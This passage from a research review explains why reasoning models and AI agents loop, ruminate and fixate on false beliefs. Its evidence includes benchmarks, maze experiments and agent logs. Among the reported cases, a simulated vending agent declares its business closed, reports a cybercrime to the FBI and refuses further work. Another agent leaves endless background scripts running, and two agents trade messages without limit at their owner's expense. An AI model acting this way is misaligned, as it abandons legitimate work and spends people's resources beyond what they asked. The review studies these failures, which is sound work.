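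Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly bounced between the start and the hub. Only 5.48% of its walks reached the goal, although picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter paths, the model learned the decision at the hub and the loops disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader had noticed a mistake in how the training handled padding tokens, so the researchers retrained the small models. Some results changed, but the main conclusions did not.)

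In another version of the maze, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths too. At temperature 1, about 72% of the model's walks then reached the goal, so randomness helped a lot. However, they took 67.4 steps on average, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would need. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the correct step still has too little probability, so the model wastes many steps before choosing it by chance. The real models showed the same pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer chains than their teacher.

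The derivation may also explain why the ordinary chat versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models barely looped on the same problems. Their training text contains less backtracking and restating, so they have less of an easy alternative to fall back on. Reinforcement learning does not obviously help. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its greedy responses, and a version trained further with a light round of reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

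### When the same mistake keeps returning

In some loops, the model makes progress before repeating a mistake. Another AIME problem is to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then fixed the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which isn't available. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, restarted the analysis, and made the same mistake about five more times.

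To study this pattern, the researchers removed the hard decision from the maze. In the new training walks, every path from the hub was equally likely, and a walk that reached the wrong end point went back to the start and tried again. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but greedy decoding always selects the most probable path, even if its lead is small. The errors persisted from one visit to the next, so the model kept choosing the same path instead of trying others. It took its most-used path almost 12 times per walk on average, and only 44% of walks reached the goal.

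At least part of the model's bias toward certain paths must come from what it learned in training. Self-conditioning, in which a path becomes more likely because the model has just taken it and its text now mentions it, can't explain all of the bias. The researchers compared the model's rankings at consecutive visits to the hub. The top-ranked option stayed the same in 80% of cases, as self-conditioning would predict. But the second-ranked option also stayed the same in 60% of cases, when chance would give only about 20–25%. Greedy decoding never takes the second option, so its position can't come from the model copying its own choice.

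Pipis and colleagues fixed the problem with a small change to the training data. They lowered the probability of each path by 0.1 once a walk had tried it, and shared the difference among the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path had a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four had 0.225. With this training, the greedy walks never repeated a path and all of them reached the goal, probably because the gap of 0.125 was larger than the model's typical errors. The method resembles a repetition penalty, but it applies to whole choices instead of tokens, and the model learns it during training. They tested it only on the maze. For real models, they suggest adding short hints to the teacher's text at the points that the student finds hardest.

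Without the margin, a positive temperature also nearly eliminated looping in this maze. About 99% of walks reached the goal at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 their average length almost exactly matched the ideal. Randomness therefore works well when the learned probabilities are only slightly wrong, but poorly when a hard step has lost most of its probability.

The loop in the digit problem probably involved both kinds of error. When the researchers restarted both models from the contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in 50 out of 50 attempts and the student in only 19, so the student's probabilities were far off. A maze with ten paths shows how the two errors can combine. The training walks took the correct path half the time and divided the other half equally among four wrong ones, giving each 0.125. At first, the model cannot distinguish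 the correct path from the others. After a failed attempt, it can identify the path it just tried, which has a probability of 0.125 in the training data. It still cannot distinguish between the other nine, so they share the remaining 0.875 equally, at about 0.097 each. The path that just failed is therefore the most probable option, and greedy decoding takes it again.

Once a loop starts, the self-reinforcement effect makes it harder to leave. When the researchers turned one in a thousand training examples into an endless loop, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as each loop continued. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns from the hub rose from 6 to 34.

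A long loop can trap even a better model. Later in the digit problem, the student kept listing the same sets of three digits. When the teacher took over from that point with greedy decoding, it continued the loop in all five attempts.

### Ideas circle before words repeat

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied loops with tasks designed to provoke them. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 tasks of seven kinds. Three kinds involve long calculations, such as working out a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi or a circle of 30 people who each make a claim about whether their neighbours are lying.

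The researchers distinguish number loops, in which a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentences recur. At temperature 0.6, number loops appeared in all kinds of open model. Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models, affecting between 4% and 45% of their responses, compared with less than 3% for models without reasoning training. Commercial models did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 producing statement loops in 0.3% of responses and number loops in 4–5% when their reasoning modes were on.

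The figures for number loops may include correct answers. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros. The benchmark would count this as a loop for any model that writes one digit per token. Duan and colleagues justify their threshold by stating that no task needs more than 500 digits, which this example contradicts. The figures for statement loops don't have this problem.

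To see how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and traced the order in which the model visited them. Before any sentence repeated word for word, the models were already cycling through the same few clusters, which were full of phrases such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." The cycling started early enough for the researchers to build an early-warning method on it.

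The change to exact repetition was abrupt. Entropy dropped to nearly zero, and the hidden states for the same word became almost identical from one cycle to the next. Just before that, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words help trigger the loop. They may equally be a symptom, since a model that has run out of useful steps would write them more often even if they played no part in triggering the loop. The researchers did not remove the words to see whether the loop still occurred.

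Their explanation of why loops last also rests on attention. When the two models predicted a token, they attended mainly to the very beginning of the text and to roughly the last 128 tokens, which makes a V shape when attention is plotted by position. This pattern is normal and usually works well because recent text is the most relevant. But once the recent text consists of repeated sentences, the model bases its next token mostly on those repetitions, and each new copy pushes older, more varied text out of the last 128 or so tokens. This explanation fits the self-reinforcement effect, but the evidence is again a correlation.

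Raising the temperature reduced statement loops much more than number loops. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, statement loops fell from 61% of responses at temperature 0.1 to 4% at temperature 1, while number loops fell from 31% to 15%.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models within a family loop less, but Duan and colleagues reported no significant link between looping and model size. The table compares their results for two model families, using the lowest temperature in each study.

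| Model | Parameters | Pipis and colleagues: loops on AIME | Duan and colleagues: statement loops on LoopBench | Duan and colleagues: number loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% | – | – |
| | 7 billion | 49% | 61% | 31% |
| | 14 billion | – | 45% | 30% |
| | 32 billion | 37% | 45% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | – | 10% | 25% |
| | 14 billion | – | 7% | 30% |
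| | 32 billion | – | 8% | 33% |

Most of the conflict comes from pooling different model families and types of loop. Within each family, statement loops mostly become rarer as models get larger, as on AIME, although the improvement stops at 14 billion parameters. Number loops follow no consistent pattern, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common with size. If some number loops are correct strings of zeros, a model that calculates better could be recorded as looping more often.

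A model's family can matter more than its size, so comparing across families also hides the effect of size. Qwen3-8B, for example, produced far fewer statement loops than the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Distillation doesn't necessarily lead to frequent looping either, since a newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of only 7%.

Duan and colleagues found loops in only 10–17% of the distilled models' responses to AIME 2025, while Pipis and colleagues found them in 37–49% of responses to two years of AIME problems with greedy decoding. The rates differ because Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1, a little randomness (temperature 0.1) and a different definition of a loop. On the 30 problems in AIME 2025, their 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models differed by only two looping responses, which is too few to show a trend.

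A third set of results supports the link with size. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) measured the share of failed AIME 2025 attempts in which the model kept resuming from a point it had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, the share fell from 83% at 1.5 billion parameters to 52% at 7 billion and 44% at 14 billion. With nucleus sampling, it was 48%, 38% and 28%. Reasoning loops therefore seem to become rarer as models of the same kind grow, but size does not protect against number loops or a poor training recipe.

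### Rumination and overthinking

Many reasoning chains go in circles without repeating a sentence 20 times. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) introduced the term "rumination" for this. In one example, R1 had to work out how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 calculated the correct answer, three, and then examined the phrase "half that much" three more times before giving it.

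In a harder example, R1 had to work out how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. It reached the correct answer, 720, on its first pass. It then tried another method that gave 240, was still comparing the two answers in its thirteenth cycle of reasoning, and had arrived at 480 by the twentieth.

The study measured rumination by counting repeated five-word sequences and calculating how varied the vocabulary was. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more phrases and used a narrower range of words.

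It also tested whether longer reasoning gives better answers. The researchers generated 50 reasoning chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted them by length. On many problems, and on average, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Multiplication showed a similar pattern for numbers of seven to twelve digits, where accuracy peaked at a medium length and dropped considerably for very long chains. R1 was always right on smaller numbers and almost always wrong on larger ones, whatever the length of its reasoning.

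This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A chain may be long because the model made an early mistake and never recovered, and the researchers found cases like that. They also found cases where the extra reasoning did cause the error, because R1 had the right answer, rejected it after checking, and gave a wrong one.

Cutting chains short gives more direct evidence. On simple school mathematics problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average without a limit. When researchers stopped it early and made it answer, they could save nearly half of those tokens without substantially reducing accuracy. Much of the later reasoning on easy problems was therefore unnecessary, though mostly harmless.

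*Know When to Stop* (2026) reviews a study by Zhou and colleagues of "negative flips", in which longer reasoning turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. In more than 67% of these flips, the model openly reconsidered its approach before abandoning it. In reasoning chains from Nvidia's Nemotron models, the word "alternatively" was about four times as common in incorrect chains as in correct ones, although difficult problems probably produce both more errors and more alternatives. Another 2026 analysis in the same review found that models spend a substantial part of their reasoning confirming results they already have, which rarely catches an error. Suppressing these checks reduced token use by 20.3%.

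The forum post *fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance* reports that Google's Gemma 4 12B also loses correct answers by reasoning further. It describes training probes, small classifiers that read the model's hidden states, to stop the reasoning before this happens. This raised the model's accuracy somewhat, but the post calls the probes' own accuracy disappointing and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for other models.

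### When checking again is worth it

Whether another check helps depends on how likely the current answer is to be right. Let $a$ be the probability that it is right, $f$ the probability that a check fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the probability that a check spoils a right one. A check changes expected accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - ab,$$

which is positive only if $f/b > a/(1-a)$. Suppose a check fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, checking raises expected accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If it has a 90% chance, checking lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and costs tokens as well. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same habit can help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones.

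What makes $f$ large? Wolf and colleagues treat a solution as a path through a tree, in which each step leads to several possible next steps. If each of 20 steps has an 80% chance of being right, a single attempt succeeds only about 1% of the time, and longer solutions quickly become hopeless. After a failed attempt, the model reflects and marks one step as wrong. In the theory, this lowers the step's score in later attempts:

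$$\ell(\text{step}) = \ell_0(\text{step}) - \eta \times (\text{number of times the model has marked it}).$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the original score and $\eta$ sets how strongly the model responds. With $\eta = 0.5$, four marks reduce a step's relative likelihood to about 14% of its original value.

The number of attempts the model needs then depends on which step it marks. If it reliably finds the earliest error, it rules out every continuation of that error at once, so the number of attempts grows only moderately with the length of the solution, instead of exponentially. If it marks only late errors, it eliminates one small branch at a time. For a 20-step solution in which the marks always fall in the second half, the theory predicts that the chance of a correct first step would not improve for about a thousand attempts. The theory also shows that raising the score of steps that seem right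 can backfire, because the model becomes more likely to repeat a wrong step it has endorsed.

In the digit problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B detected an error when it wrote that the last digit could not be zero. The zero resulted from a mistake several steps earlier, in the sum it required of the three remaining digits, and the model repeated that mistake at every restart. Rumination on a correct answer is different because there is no error to find, so checking can only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one.

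The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected, but this clearly happens in the failed AIME attempts. Wolf and colleagues present the theory as an account of when re-checking can work, and their measurements on real models are mixed. In successful AIME solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they estimated the chance of a correct final answer before and after each self-correction. Most corrections barely changed it, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. Re-checking therefore seems to help through a few important corrections, which makes it hard to know in advance when to stop.

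### A different loop in newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly small, and the newest ones in LoopBench date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But Anthropic's 2026 reports on two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview, describe a related problem called "answer thrashing".

In answer thrashing, a model reaches one answer in its reasoning but writes another. It acknowledges the mistake, tries again, and writes the wrong answer again. The summary page *Answer Thrashing* describes a case in which Mythos Preview repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" although it had calculated 405 or 810 mW in its reasoning. Similar loops occurred with variable names in code. While the model was stuck, its text expressed confusion, anger and distress. It usually recovered and finished the task, but occasionally gave up and returned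 an empty answer.

The model finds the error every time, but that isn't enough to correct it. The self-reinforcement effect may explain this, since each failed correction adds another copy of the wrong answer to the context.

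## Repeated tool calls and endless exchanges between agents

A reasoning model stuck in a loop reads only its own text, but an agent that calls a tool also gets information from outside, such as a search result, a list of files or an error message. This outside information often ends the loop. But if the tool returns the same result as last time, the agent has nothing new to work with and can repeat itself again.

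Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write an agent's choice of its next action as

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the user's request, each $a$ is an earlier action, each $o$ is the observation that came back, and $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. If the agent repeats a call and gets the same observation, the only addition to this input is a second copy of both. The self-reinforcement effect suggests that the copy makes a third call more likely, although the experiments behind that effect used sentences, not tool calls. *DeLoop* (2026), which trains agents to avoid repetition, defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses the term "blind retry" for a call whose result the agent already has.

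### An ambiguous result

Coding agents often reopen the same part of a file or rerun nearly the same search. According to *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), this commonly happens when the agent lacks the evidence to tell whether its last call answered its question. For example, an empty search result may mean that no match exists or that the search was badly worded.

Running the same search again cannot separate the two explanations. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same call, the second answer was certain once the first had arrived, so it leaves the probability of any hypothesis $h$ unchanged:

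$$P(h \mid o, o) = P(h \mid o).$$

Only a different call can help.

In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic (2026) describes an agent at the company Funnel that answers questions about company data. The agent repeated a database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded. In one of these runs, it was trying to retrieve more data through a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result. Each call returned the same preview, and the agent ran the query again.

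Both runs used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which Funnel was comparing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The company randomly assigned each new task to one of the models and ran both on the same platform, so differences in their average behaviour should come from the models. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus. But it made 19 tool calls per task on average, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish.

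The harness also had faults. Some saved instructions referred to database tables and fields that did not exist, some tool descriptions were ambiguous, and nothing stopped the agent from repeating a call. Opus worked around most of these problems, so they alone were not enough to cause a loop. GLM-5.2 was evidently more vulnerable to them, and Catovic saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B.

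To measure how much the harness contributed, Funnel would have to rerun the same tasks on GLM-5.2 with the faults repaired. Catovic says the model now works well but gives no figures to support this and doesn't say how many tasks the original test included.

### A fault that does not go away

Retrying a failed call makes sense at first. Suppose that 20% of faults are permanent, and that a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing before each retry. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

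$$P(\text{permanent} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^n}.$$

In an invented example, the first retry has a 40% chance of working. If five retries have failed, the sixth has about a 6% chance, and after ten failures the next has about a 0.2% chance. In any case like this, the value of another attempt falls with each failure.

To get past a permanent fault, an agent has to change something. In one bug-fixing task studied in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), the testing program pytest was missing, and the agent fixed this by installing it.

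Otani and colleagues recorded an agent that reworded a failed search twice and then repeated it. Gemini-3-Flash had to find out whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert was a writer and film producer as well as a director, using a search tool that returned only the top result. It asked whether Schlesinger was a writer and producer, then asked about the occupations of "director John Schlesinger", and then dropped the word "director". All three searches failed. In its next reasoning text, the model described the search as just beginning, and it repeated the third query word for word.

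This run came from an experiment that varied the model and the way the harness used it. In one setup, the model chose one call at a time and saw each result before choosing the next. In the other, it wrote a complete plan in advance and revised it only when a call failed. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one identical repeated call, on sets of one to five questions about Wikipedia articles. For these results, the search tool retrieved ten documents instead of one.

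| Model | One call at a time | Complete plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 45.5% | 5.9% |

The model clearly matters, since two of the four almost never repeated a call in either setup. The harness matters too, because planning in advance removed most of the repetition in the other two. The quality of the tool also matters, since Gemini-3-Flash's rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9% when the search returned only its top result.

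Otani and colleagues suggest that a model revising a whole plan has to consider the final goal, which makes it less likely to retry the latest step, but they did not test this explanation. Their count of tasks with repeated calls also includes those with a single harmless repeat, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy was only about one percentage point lower when it worked one call at a time. The difference could be much larger for Gemini-3-Flash. On GraphQ, a set of database questions, it repeated calls in 36% of tasks when working step by step and in none when planning ahead, and its accuracy was 17 points lower when working step by step.

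### Two requirements that conflict

An agent can also alternate between two actions, a pattern that *ProcCtrlBench* writes as A → B → A → B. Suppose one test requires a function to return an empty list when it finds nothing, while another part of the program crashes unless it gets a "none" value instead. The agent changes the list to "none" to stop the crash, but then the test fails, so it changes the value back and the program crashes again.

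Each edit fixes the latest error and brings back the other. The error messages are accurate, and each differs from the one before, so every step looks like a sensible response to new information. This is a two-step cycle, like the one between 1 and −1 in the earlier example of an attractor. The agent has to consider both requirements together to leave the cycle. It might then repair the part that crashes, or report that no solution satisfies both.

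*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The agent used Jev, a fast model that scores a list of possible actions without writing out its reasoning. Its task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave, but it had put the tomato in without cooling it. The agent then examined the microwave and found it closed, opened it and saw the tomato, closed it, and examined it again.

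To cool the tomato, Jev had to take it out of the microwave, which would have undone the half of the goal it had already achieved. This may be why Jev kept leaving the tomato there, though the log isn't enough to confirm it. On its own, Jev continued until it reached the 100-step limit. In another run, a larger language model took over for two steps, opened the microwave and removed the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34.

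In this cycle, the agent kept choosing the same actions in the same kitchen states, although no step was an error and consecutive observations differed.

### Two agents that keep answering each other

If each message between agents has a probability $e$ of ending the conversation, the conversation lasts $1/e$ messages on average, or ten messages when $e$ is 10%. The relay instruction that Shapira and colleagues gave Ash and Flux pushed $e$ close to zero because it required each reply to include a follow-up question for the other agent.

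A check for repeated observations would not have caught this exchange, because the messages kept changing. The researcher had started it by asking how agents coordinate. The two agents turned the question into a project and saved the result as a reusable skill. They stopped only when the owner, who was paying for the exchange but had not asked for it, intervened. The exchange was cheap, but the same method would cost more with agents that write faster.

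The two endless scripts that Ash launched to update and watch a file were a different kind of loop. They ran without the model, so clearing the agent's context would not stop them. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly answered that the processes would waste resources, conflict with each other and be hard to shut down. But it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

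Ash also diagnosed Flux's confusion about a supposed twin while it was happening, but did not intervene. As with answer thrashing, describing the problem correctly did not end it.

Flux's background job used OpenClaw's scheduler, which can start a new agent turn even when nobody has messaged the agent. OpenClaw also wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 turns a day. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, so a more reliable scheduler might have produced more activity.

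### How often agents repeat steps

Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and escalating token use across seven multi-agent frameworks. Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of failures, MAST, includes step repetition, in which an agent repeats completed steps without making progress. Step repetition accounted for 15.7% of the failures they recorded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the catalogue to other agents and gives the same percentage, which was probably taken from the original study rather than measured again.

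In its other counts, which are new, step repetition was the most common failure for every model tested, with 86 instances for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. But it appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A repeated step is therefore poor evidence that a run is failing, at least for tasks that involve a lot of exploration.

Coding agents show why the definition matters. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on 30 Python bugs with each of two models. They looked for exact duplicates (two consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments). Qwen3-Coder-Plus made none, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only three, each time doing something different at the next step.

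The researchers also searched for looser loops by comparing stretches of activity on features such as the tool used, the length of its output and whether an error occurred. This flagged 36 stretches in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs, 32 of which were followed by another loop later in the same run. It flagged 19 in Qwen3-Coder-Plus's runs, 16 of which were followed by another loop. In one run, the agent kept writing new exploratory scripts instead of inspecting the relevant code, a pattern that a search for identical calls would miss. But some of the flagged stretches were reasonable. The researchers checked eight from that run by hand and judged six of the warnings justified.

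Smaller models repeat exact calls far more often. *DeLoop* reports loops in 57% of tasks for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tool-use tasks. In 69.8% of tasks, the model proposed a call it had already made. The share was 71.3% when the harness returned the earlier result instead of running the repeated call, so having the answer in context did not stop the model from requesting it again.

Some evidence suggests that loops cause failures rather than merely accompany them. Yu and colleagues set up Jev's harness to substitute Jev's next-best option whenever it was about to take the same action in the same state for a third time, without help from another model. Success rose from 78% to 89% on ALFWorld and from 39% to 62% on a navigation task. Repetition thus caused about half of the failures on ALFWorld, though Jev is much simpler than the models in most agents.

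### Loops written into the code

In the cases above, a better choice by the model could have ended most of the loops. A developer can also write a program that keeps calling the model until it gives an acceptable answer. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```python
success = False
while not success:
    reply = model(prompt)
    success = is_valid(reply)
```

If the model gives a valid reply 90% of the time, this code needs 1.1 calls on average, and the developer may never notice a problem. But if a user's request makes a valid reply impossible, the code runs forever. With greedy decoding, even one invalid reply is enough to cause this, because the prompt does not change and the model should give the same reply every time.

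Hou and colleagues found this structure in LiteRAG, an open-source project whose planner requests a plan from a model. If the program can't read the plan, it discards the error and tries again. It also tries again if a later check rejects the plan. Neither kind of retry has a limit on attempts, time or tokens.

Popular frameworks for building agents offer such limits, but developers may leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent is limited to ten turns per round, and a reviewing agent starts a new round whenever it rejects the work. The number of rounds is still unlimited, so an effective limit has to cover the whole feedback loop.

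The researchers built IAL-Scan to find these "infinite agentic loops" in source code without running it. The program works in four stages:

1. It converts each project into a common list of facts: where the code calls a model or tool, what makes it continue, what it adds to the history, and what limits exist. This includes loops that a framework creates behind the scenes, such as a group chat between agents.
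2. It connects these facts in a graph, with an arrow wherever execution can pass from one operation to another.
3. It finds groups of operations that can all reach one another, since execution can circulate within such a group indefinitely. It keeps those that the agent can actually enter and that involve costly calls or a growing history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the repeated path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count.

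Hou and colleagues applied this to 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, which together used eight frameworks. The analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then removed those that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. Two researchers inspected each by hand and confirmed 68 (91.9%) in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
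| Tool calls that continue as long as the model requests them | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 | 4 |

The six false alarms all had a working limit that was hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

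The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven further failures when they reviewed 239 places that only general-purpose AI tools had flagged. The filtering step was also unstable. In two repeat runs, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. However, a confirmed failure means only that the code allows an endless run, which users may not have experienced.

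Well-resourced developers make the same mistake. One of the confirmed failures was in a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for other companies. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. There is no limit on the number of attempts, so if the model kept returning nothing, copies of that sentence would keep accumulating in the history.

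## How context and memory hold an agent to a false belief or a single goal

An agent can take a different action at every step and still make no progress if every action rests on the same false belief. In this kind of fixation, the belief recurs because the agent rereads it each time it chooses an action.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to put whatever the model needs from earlier steps into the context. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) lists what a harness may include: past steps and their outcomes, current goals and subgoals, plans, reminders and a record of progress. The model often wrote the goals and the progress record itself, so if they contain an error, the model receives it back as a starting point for the next step.

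### How a guess becomes a fact

In this invented log, an agent has to find out why a company's Monday sales report is empty. The real cause is a fault in the report's template.

| Step | What happens | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A query for Monday's sales returns no rows, because the agent typed the wrong year | "The database may have lost Monday's data" |
| 40 | The harness replaces the history with a memory summary | "Known: Monday's data is lost. Goal: restore it from backup" |
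| 41 | The backup folder refuses access | "Someone locked the backups after the loss" |
| 55 | A different query returns 18,204 rows for Monday | "These must be leftovers from before the loss" |
| 56 | The agent emails the database team | "Please carry out an emergency restore" |

At step 4, the context contained the guess and the faulty query behind it, so the agent could still have spotted the wrong year. The summary at step 40 left out the query and the word "may", and added a goal that made sense only if the guess was right. Agents often lack access to backups, which would explain the refusal at step 41, but the summary suggested a more dramatic explanation. By step 55, the agent had found the data it believed lost and explained it away.

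Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much harm the summary did. For a belief $h$ and new evidence $e$,

$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\text{not } h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Suppose the empty result at step 4 justified 60% confidence that the data was lost, and that finding 18,204 rows is nine times as likely if the data is intact as if it was lost. An agent that was still 60% confident would drop to 14% after seeing the rows. If "Known" in the summary makes the agent treat the belief as 99% certain, the same evidence only lowers its confidence to 92%, and the agent would need three such findings to fall below 50%.

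The false belief is even harder to correct if the agent explains the evidence away. If it decides that leftover rows are fairly common after a loss, it might treat them as only 1.5 times as likely when the data is intact as when it is lost. Its confidence then stays above 98%, and it would need twelve such findings to change its mind. Language models do not apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows two separate problems. The summary overstated the belief, and the belief then led the agent to discount the evidence against it.

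### False beliefs in Pokémon

Long video games make this easy to observe because the true state of the game is on record. In 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s. His harness regularly condensed the history into summaries and kept a list of goals in the context. False information about the game sometimes spread through the summaries and goals, which *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team's technical report on the model, calls "context poisoning". The false information could take a very long time to remove, and meanwhile the model pursued irrelevant or impossible goals.

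In one example, a thirsty guard in the original game blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini was playing the original but spent many hours looking for the tea. This error probably started in the model's weights, since it had learned about both versions in training, but the goal list then made it persist. For a second run, Zhang told the model to disregard what it knew and play as if it were new to the game. That prevented several such mix-ups, but the model also lost some useful knowledge.

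Anthropic later ran something closer to a controlled test. Its article *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains how its Claude models keep notes from one session to the next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, describes the test in detail. Claude was playing *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. The player can drop down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up, and dropping down puts them back on the road they came by.

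Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark and at some point wrongly noted that the building stood east of Mt. Moon. When it left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already passed the mountain and marked the crossing as done. A few steps later it fell down the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west and did not correct the note.

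The researchers then had Claude compare the folder containing the false note with the records of its earlier sessions. Claude found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City on the far side. When it used the uncorrected notes, it fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop rather than keep looping, but the harness automatically replied with an instruction to continue. Claude retreated to the previous town for supplies and never reached Cerulean City.

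Both attempts began with the same mistake in memory, and correcting it changed the outcome, so this is better evidence that the mistake caused the failure than a log of a single failure would be. But it is only one example, and the review could also have improved other notes. Claude noticed that it was looping but remained stuck, because it knew that it kept falling but not which note was wrong.

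### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simulated vending machine business. Each step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and has an assistant agent restock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. At each step the model sees the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and it can save anything else in a notepad or one of two databases.

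Each model had five runs, and a person with no knowledge of the task did it once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the person. But every model had runs that collapsed, and Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

The collapses usually began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived because its expected delivery date had come. The supplier emailed this date after the order, and that morning the agent told its assistant to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem, but many agents kept believing that the goods had arrived and looked for another explanation of the error.

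In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated the error as a system failure. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced by email that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it continued to charge the daily $2 fee. Since the agent believed the business no longer existed, it took the charge for theft and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. It then refused to do any more work, although it still had $476.

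Each new belief in this chain explained the latest surprise and depended on the belief before it. By the time the agent wrote to the FBI, checking the stockroom would have seemed pointless, because it no longer believed it had a business.

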